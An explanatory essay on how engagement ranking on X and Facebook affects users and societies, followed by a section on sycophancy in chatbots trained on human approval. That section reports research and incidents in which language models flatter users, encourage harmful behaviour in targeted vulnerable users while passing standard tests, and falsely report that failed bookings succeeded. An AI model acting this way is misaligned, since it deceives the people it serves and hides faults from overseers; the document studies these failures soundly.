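The companies have a good argument for ranking posts somehow, since newest-first feeds tend to bury the posts people care about most. The Knight essay criticizes engagement ranking but also calls a return to newest-first feeds unrealistic. Accounts with large followings do best in those feeds, as they do in ranked ones. Ranking also finds material that no single account supplies, such as videos about restaurants in one small town.

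Companies rank posts by more than clicks. Three Facebook managers, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), explain in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* that the company asks people whether a post was worth their time and adjusts the weights to match. When Twitter published part of its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute found that the formula gave a high weight to the chance that a user would say "not interested". Facebook removes or demotes some harmful posts whatever their scores. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw Facebook's ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation, and that the company has a team to track this down.

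Platforms also survey users, so they do not simply maximise clicks. But surveys produce far less data than clicks do, so they mostly correct a system that still learns from behaviour. The surveys behind Facebook's 2018 change did not stop the company from giving heavy weight to reshares. Kleinberg and his co-authors argue that even a little information of another kind can help a company distinguish what users value from what they find hard to resist. Surveys could do more good if companies let the results overrule engagement data when the two conflict.

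### What platforms disclose

Most large platforms explain which signals they use but not how much each one counts. Since 2023, Meta has published "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram that describe in general terms the kinds of predictions behind each feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main factors in their recommendations. Neither the cards nor the required statements give an outsider enough detail to repeat the calculation for Juan's two posts.

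X has gone further. It released code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). In July, Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The release on 13 August was much fuller and included the weights. It made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began letting regular posters download a file showing whether its systems had labelled their account or posts.

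The weights show what X's engineers count as success. A like is worth 0.5 and each second spent on a post is worth 0.004, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so a predicted 125 seconds of reading adds as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian security site, in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as a like. X makes several adjustments after adding up the score.

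Outsiders still can't be sure that X runs exactly the code it publishes. They also lack the user data from which its models learn, and they can't tell from the weights alone what any one person will see. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, raised a similar objection in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* to an earlier, partial release, which left out the training data and the final model. Full disclosure also has a drawback, because it shows people who want attention exactly what to aim for. Two weeks after the August release, Houghton (2026) was already advising musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* on how to use X's treatment of videos, replies and links to promote their work.

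## What harm engagement ranking has been shown to cause

Outsiders can learn from X's published weights what its engineers reward, but not how the ranking affects people who read the feed. Critics claim that ranking changes what people see, that it changes what they feel or believe, and that it has damaged whole societies. The evidence for the first claim is strong, and the evidence for the second is mixed. Hardly any evidence isolates the effect of ranking on a society. Critics also cite studies of people who quit a platform, but these don't isolate the effect of ranking either, because quitting also removes friends' photographs, adverts and private groups.

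### What people see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed, to separate the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow. Each participant then rated all the tweets in random order.

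The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely tweets or people vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD puts the average ranked tweet above about 68 percent of the newest-first tweets, and a difference of 0.06 SD puts it above about 52 percent.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with newest-first (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
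| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones. Milli and her co-authors then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had asked for. The re-sorted tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Asking users what they want would therefore correct one fault of engagement ranking but might make another worse, though a platform could choose from far more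 than twenty tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit captured only one moment.

Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking conflicted with its users' values, and replies may be part of the reason. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with posts the ranking promoted. Users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but the posts they replied to matched their values less closely, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who argue with a post may see more posts they disagree with. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people and did not test this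 feedback loop experimentally.

Ranking also changes whose posts users see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in X users' ranked and chronological feeds in 2023. Posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists were 27 percent more common. Ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

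Facebook's ranking had a different effect, seeming to make the feed less civil but its sources more trustworthy. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 American election. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), this cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

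Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, disputed the second half of that finding. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some of them to suppress false claims of voter fraud. Guess and his co-authors had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi's team found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in this period. The experiment's comparison group had therefore been using a feed with unusually little news from untrustworthy sources.

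The emergency changes probably do not account for the whole difference. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the newest-first feed, the ranked feed had about 59. Undoing a 24 percent cut would bring that to about 78, still fewer than 100. This check is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. But the dispute shows that a company can change what researchers are measuring during an experiment. It also shows that Facebook could reduce misinformation when it chose to, and some employees said it later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

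The evidence on social media best supports a warning about proxy objectives. For political tweets, Milli's audit found a gap between what Twitter's ranking selected and what users said they wanted. That finding doesn't depend on whether anyone's politics or health changed.

### Whether the feed changes political attitudes

Guess's study was one of several that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes another, in which Facebook removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a third, which reduced what people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics.

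| Change to the feed | Participants | What happened to the feed | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content | No detectable change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news | No detectable change, but users knew less about the news |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Their share fell from 54 to 36 percent | No detectable change on eight measures |

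These results are strong evidence against the idea that a person's feed quickly makes them more extreme. Nyhan and his co-authors could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also found fewer echo chambers than many critics had supposed. The median American user got half of what they saw from like-minded sources, and only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from such sources.

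Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. But the company helped shape the research questions, and Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence, though he still called the studies rigorous. A more basic limit is that politics made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook, so rearranging the feed could not greatly change the political content a typical user saw.

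X has much more political content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment run there without the company's help. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic practice, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of the average feed.

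The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. Users who saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts then rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a comparison group did, while those who saw 23 percent more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. People with the calmer feed also reported less anger and sadness while reading it, but not in the survey afterwards.

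Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison makes a small effect sound lasting, but they surveyed people the day after the experiment and could not tell whether the effect persisted. Given the margins of error, the true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four degrees. The experiment also does not conflict much with the Facebook results. Answers on such scales usually have a standard deviation of 20 degrees or more, so a two-degree shift is about 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small for Nyhan's team to have ruled out.

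Gauthier's team tested X's real feed, whereas Piccardi's team had tested one they made themselves. Gauthier's team assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. X already offered both, so the researchers could study people who switched in either direction.

Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved some of their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Neither change affected party loyalty, hostility to the other party or wellbeing.

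Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while using the ranked feed. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared more often in their chronological feeds too. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years has already made such choices, and turning the ranking off doesn't undo them. This could also explain why the Facebook experiments found no effect, since they turned the ranking off for people who had long been using it.

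The explanation is plausible but unproven. Only 1,206 of the participants started on the chronological feed. They had chosen it, were older and better educated than the others, and may have differed in unmeasured ways. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. The results come from one platform in one summer, and opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents.

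A company's ranking moved users' opinions on a war and a criminal case to the right without their choosing it, and switching the ranking off did not move those opinions back. That is a warning, even though a shift to the right is not a harm in itself and many people would welcome it. The evidence that algorithms make citizens hate each other is weaker. Hostile posts can have that effect, but nobody has yet shown that X's or Facebook's ordinary ranking adds enough of them to do so.

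### Wellbeing with and without the platform

The best evidence on wellbeing comes from paying people to stop using a platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that did this with Facebook before the 2018 American elections. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that a larger team repeated the experiment in 2020 with both Facebook and Instagram.

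| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,700 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time off the platform | Four weeks, compared with none | Six weeks, compared with one | Six weeks, compared with one |
| Gain in wellbeing | 0.09 SD | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Where the time went | Television, friends and family | Mostly other apps | Other apps |

The gains are small. The average psychological treatment improves emotional state by about 0.27 SD, more than four times the Facebook result in 2020. The Instagram result was also too uncertain to meet the researchers' own threshold after they adjusted for testing many outcomes. All three figures rely on self-reported feelings, and participants knew they had left the platform.

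In 2018, quitting Facebook made people's political views 0.16 standard deviations less polarised, but they also knew less about the news. In 2020, quitting did not change their political attitudes. The economist Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on both experiments, suggested to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that people hear so much about politics during a presidential election that Facebook adds little.

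None of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking, and the best-known study of Facebook's early years found harm that ranking could not have caused. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compares surveys of students before and after it arrived, using colleges that did not yet have it as a control. Facebook worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had no News Feed at the time, as Allcott and colleagues note. Simple profiles and photographs were enough to do harm, so replacing the ranking would not necessarily remove that harm.

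Tests of ranking itself have found only passing effects on mood. Tweets selected by Twitter's ranking made participants in Milli's study angrier and slightly happier. Participants in Piccardi's study felt calmer only while they were reading. In Gauthier's experiment, seven weeks on a different feed made no measurable difference to wellbeing.

### The dispute over teenagers

The public debate is mostly about children, whom the 2020 experiments excluded. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He pointed out that the rise began as teenagers moved their social lives onto phones, affected girls most, and occurred in several English-speaking countries at about the same time. In his account, phones deprive children of sleep, attention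 and time with friends, and social media exposes girls to constant comparison.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and said that the science did not support its central claim. She wrote that many researchers had looked for large effects and had found small, mixed or no associations. Where heavy use and depression are linked, the reason may be that depressed teenagers turn to social media more. She also feared that blaming phones would distract people from other causes, such as poverty, discrimination and violence.

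Part of the dispute is over how to interpret the correlation between technology use and adolescents' wellbeing. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his colleagues objected that this figure combined boys with girls and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at up to about 0.2. Squaring 0.2 gives 4 percent of the variation, which is ten times as much but still a small share, and the correlation doesn't show whether the social media use or the lower wellbeing came first.

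Experiments have not settled the matter. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his research partner Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed breaks from social media of a day or less, when people may feel withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which tend to help. The objection is reasonable, but the longer experiments mostly involved students and other adults, so they provide little evidence about an 11-year-old who gets a first phone. Orben's later work suggests that age matters. In British data, she and her colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged about 11 to 13 and boys aged about 14 and 15.

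Haidt has a good case that social media harms some teenagers and a much weaker one that it explains most of the decline in their mental health. If he is right about both, social media is a warning against giving children a product before anyone has tested it on them. If Odgers is right, it also shows that critics may blame a new technology for a bad trend because the two began at the same time. People could support precautions without accepting Haidt's whole account.

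### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average gain of 0.06 SD from quitting Facebook could arise if everyone felt very slightly better, if 6 percent of people improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, or if some people improved a great deal while others lost a source of support. Allcott's team found signs of such differences in 2020, when the effect of quitting Instagram seemed to come mainly from women aged 18 to 24. They had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

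A small effect on wellbeing can still harm many people when the population is large. Suppose wellbeing follows a bell curve and the lowest 5 percent of people are in serious distress. If everyone's wellbeing falls by 0.06 standard deviations, that share rises to about 5.6 percent. Among 100 million users, roughly 650,000 more people would be in distress, although the change in any one person would be too small for a survey to detect. This example assumes that everyone's wellbeing falls by the same amount, which is unlikely.

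Some individual harms are much easier to connect to ranking. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022 a coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way, and that the platforms' algorithms had shown her some of it without her requesting it. Unless designed otherwise, software that predicts interest from past behaviour will treat a child's interest in despair like an interest in football. Like the American jury verdicts of 2026, the coroner's finding concerns a particular case and does not show how common such cases are.

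The lesson from social media is that a good average outcome is poor evidence of safety. A company that tests only whether the typical user is content could miss the people its product endangers.

### What experiments on individuals leave out

Like Facebook's A/B tests, most of these experiments change the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stay the same. The effect of changing a feed can be written as two parts:

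change in a person = a × (change in own feed) + b × (change in everyone else's feeds)

Nyhan's experiment involved 23,377 people, about one in 10,000 of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month. It could measure how changing a person's feed affected that person, but not the effect of changing everyone's feeds, because other users' feeds hardly changed. That wider effect may include much of what critics fear. For example, the angrier posts that some parties blamed on ranking may also affect speeches and newspapers. These reach both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the two groups would not reveal their full effect.

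Teenagers' social lives have the same structure. A teenager who quits social media alone may lose touch with friends who stay, but friends who quit together can meet elsewhere. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if others kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. This dependence on what others do may also explain why the median user in Allcott's 2018 experiment wanted $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, even though about 80 percent of those who quit said it had been good for them.

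The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. When anti-refugee posts surged on a far-right party's Facebook page, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook, and the difference disappeared during local internet outages. This is some of the best evidence that social media can contribute to violence, but it concerns access to the posts and cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

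Other broad comparisons cast doubt on social media's role in political polarisation. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation in the United States grew most among older people, who used the internet least. In later work they found that hostility between parties had fallen in some countries, including Germany and Sweden, while it rose in the United States. Social media can't be the main cause of everything people blame on it, unless its effects depend heavily on a country's politics.

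The experiments therefore don't show whether ranking has harmed society, and anyone who claims a large b needs other evidence. Researchers can compare places only while some of them lack a technology or use a different version of it.

### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook concerns the Rohingya. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh within a year. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate, and called for prosecutors to investigate senior generals for genocide.

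The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It described the company's response as slow and ineffective. It did not say how much of the violence Facebook had caused, but asked for an independent investigation of that question. Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, which concluded in November 2018 that people had used Facebook to incite violence and that posts had been linked to harm offline. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this.

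Four things were happening at once, and ranking was only one of them:

- Millions of people came online within a few years, when the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to under two. Most used Facebook for news and had little else to check it against.
- The army ran its covert propaganda operation on the site.
- Facebook had hardly anyone who could read what people were posting. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of its reviewers spoke Burmese in early 2015.
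- Software ranked posts by predicted engagement and suggested further pages and videos.

Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's ranking systems played a central role by actively promoting hatred of the Rohingya. It cited an internal document in which staff found that more than 70 percent of the views of one video by Wirathu, a monk known for attacking Muslims, came from Facebook's "up next" suggestions. It also quoted employees who thought that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the site.

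Ranking therefore probably spread some of the hatred further than it would otherwise have gone. Nobody has estimated how much further, or whether the army would have behaved differently without ranking. Myanmar had denied most Rohingya citizenship for decades, and violence in 2012 drove about 140,000 people from their homes when very few people in the country were online. Facebook introduced its change to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, so that change could not have caused the 2017 campaign.

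A newest-first feed would still have shown the army's posts to everyone who followed its pages. Reviewers who spoke Burmese could have removed many of those posts under Facebook's existing rules, and activists in Myanmar had been warning the company about them since at least 2013. Myanmar therefore shows the danger of letting a product become a country's main source of news before the company can review posts in the local language, more than it shows the harm a badly chosen objective does by itself.

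## AI systems trained on approval and paid for by attention

When developers train a chatbot, they judge its answers partly by whether people like them. This can make the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some companies also earn money by showing chatbot users adverts or by keeping them in conversation. Developers are clearly repeating the social media pattern in how they train these systems, but it is less clear that flattery harms most users or that every company will face the same pressure to supply it.

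### How approval becomes a target

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Then, in post-training, they show it examples of good answers before using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's scores reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules, and whether users like them.

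In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

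Approval, like engagement, is a proxy objective. Developers want answers that are true and useful, but checking whether an answer is both can take a long time, while rating it takes seconds. As Goodhart's law would suggest, ratings become an unreliable measure of truth and usefulness when raters cannot tell a good answer from a pleasant one.

Suppose a user writes that a share which fell by 50 percent and then rose by 50 percent is back where it started. That is wrong, because £100 falls to £50 and then rises to only £75. One answer sets out this sum. The other agrees with the user and praises their grasp of markets. A hundred raters compare the two:

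| Raters | Prefer the correct answer | Prefer the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 who check the sum | 25 | 0 |
| 75 who do not | 15 | 60 |
| All 100 | 40 | 60 |

Training can turn this modest majority into a near-certainty. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. With the standard form of that penalty, a fully trained model would follow this rule:

new odds of flattery = old odds × (60/40)^n

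A weaker penalty makes n larger. If the model flattered the user 10 percent of the time before training, it would do so 46 percent of the time when n is 5 and 86 percent when n is 10, even though two raters in five preferred the truth. These numbers are invented. A real developer could also reward correct arithmetic, which software can check, but no software can check advice about whether to leave a husband.

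Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely gave up an answer because a user objected, but every version with some post-training gave up answers that way. When the user suggested an alternative, most of these post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Some had learned only from example answers and not yet from anyone's preferences, so the examples may already teach a model to give way.

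### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

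OpenAI's standard tests of the update's ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched the update.

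Facebook's staff had been at the same disadvantage when they weighed an uncertain harm against a measured loss of engagement. OpenAI's A/B test had the further flaw of measuring whether people liked a model that the company had just trained to be liked, so the fault appeared as a success.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results look good.

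OpenAI corrected its mistake with GPT-4o in days, whereas Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding the "angry" reaction. But users could spot the change in GPT-4o because it was sudden and extreme. If a model became slightly more agreeable with each update, users would have nothing to compare it with, and each A/B test might show a small improvement. A promise to withdraw bad updates does little to prevent this kind of drift.

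### Training on users' reactions

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on thumbs-up ratings might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and trained it repeatedly on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. In another, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure.

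Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the drug-taking and to say that failed bookings had succeeded, even though these answers went against its earlier safety training.

The researchers then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2 percent. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A social media feed that recommends despairing posts to a despairing teenager has a similar fault, which its average user never sees.

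One remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when they made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Another remedy, using a second AI model to filter out bad conversations, often helped. But in the booking task, filtering stopped the false claims of success and taught the model to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

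These experiments used only simulated users, some of whom the researchers designed to reward harmful answers. They show what training would do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Training on the reactions of a company's own users removes that protection.

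In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners and, in the variant shown here, also on the audience's comments. Another AI model checked the messages for faults. The figures below are the percentage of messages with each fault before and after training.

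| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

The study is best known for finding that a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gain means that Qwen's trained version beat the original in 57.5 percent of contests instead of half. The disinformation figure is the rise in Qwen's rate from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, in the last row of the table. Nine of the ten rates went up, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful, so the general warning is fair. But most of the increases were small, and Llama's disinformation rate fell.

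Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the models were learning to persuade people and not just to score well in a simulation.

### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases on average.

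The study's preprint (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) described two experiments on how such answers affect people, and the published version added a third. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Many participants described flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

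Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to give a stranger or how to forecast the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, and some had no discussion.

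The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62 percent of the points it raised supporting the user's leaning. Even so, the gap between people leaning in opposite directions shrank by about a fifth compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 surveyed experts, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would grow, as it should have if people took the chatbot's points at face value. With the more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's leaning 77 percent of the time, the gap hardly changed.

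Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest of the answer. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did, which fits this explanation.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cheng's team compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering one with no chatbot. People with a flattering adviser may well decide better than those with no adviser but worse than those with an honest one. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about their part in a quarrel. Neither study followed the users who cause the most concern, those who have confided in a chatbot for months.

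The two studies also disagree about what users want. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because people prefer it. In the other experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if most people like some validation and already get about as much as they want. In that case, the market would neither increase flattery nor remove it. Some users want more than others. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

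### Whether the problem is getting worse

No current model is free of sycophancy. *SPINE* (2026) measures how often a model abandons an initially correct position when a simulated user pressures it over many turns. Every model tested did so more often as the conversation went on. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave way least. Models resisted unethical requests better than false assumptions, perhaps because developers have worked harder on getting them to refuse such requests.

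The evidence conflicts on whether models are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no upward trend among models released since 2024. In November, Gubailovsky (2026) reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on a Stanford study by Owen Queen and a colleague, who retested 20 recent models for 50 quirks described in earlier papers. Nearly half of the quirks had almost disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

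The two studies measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments in a model's first reply to a request for advice, while the Stanford researchers repeated prompts from older papers. A model could give balanced first replies and still back down when challenged. Developers have had more success with other faults. The newest models, for example, hardly ever invent references. Users are annoyed when they discover an invented reference, but they may never discover that praise was undeserved.

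### Who pays for the conversation

In early 2024, security researcher Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* that AI shares five attributes that made social media harmful. They wrote that each attribute can do good or harm.

| Attribute | Its role in social media | What they expected from AI |
|---|---|---|
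| Advertising | Rewards engagement above all else | Adverts inside conversations, hard to tell from honest advice |
| Surveillance | Makes adverts more persuasive | Assistants that know users intimately |
| Virality | Spreads outrage and falsehood | Cheap falsehoods and fake personas |
| Lock-in | Keeps people where their friends are | Assistants too well trained on one user to give up |
| Monopoly | Lets a few companies treat users badly | The same few companies, or new ones like them |

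The comparison is strongest for advertising and surveillance. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the adverts, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it did not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose their adverts on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Anthropic has said it will keep adverts out of its Claude chatbot.

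A labelled advert under an answer is much less worrying than the hidden recommendation that Schneier and Sanders feared, but it still gives the company a reason to want longer and more frequent conversations. Facebook's early advertising also looked harmless, and the greater damage came from what the company did to keep people on the site.

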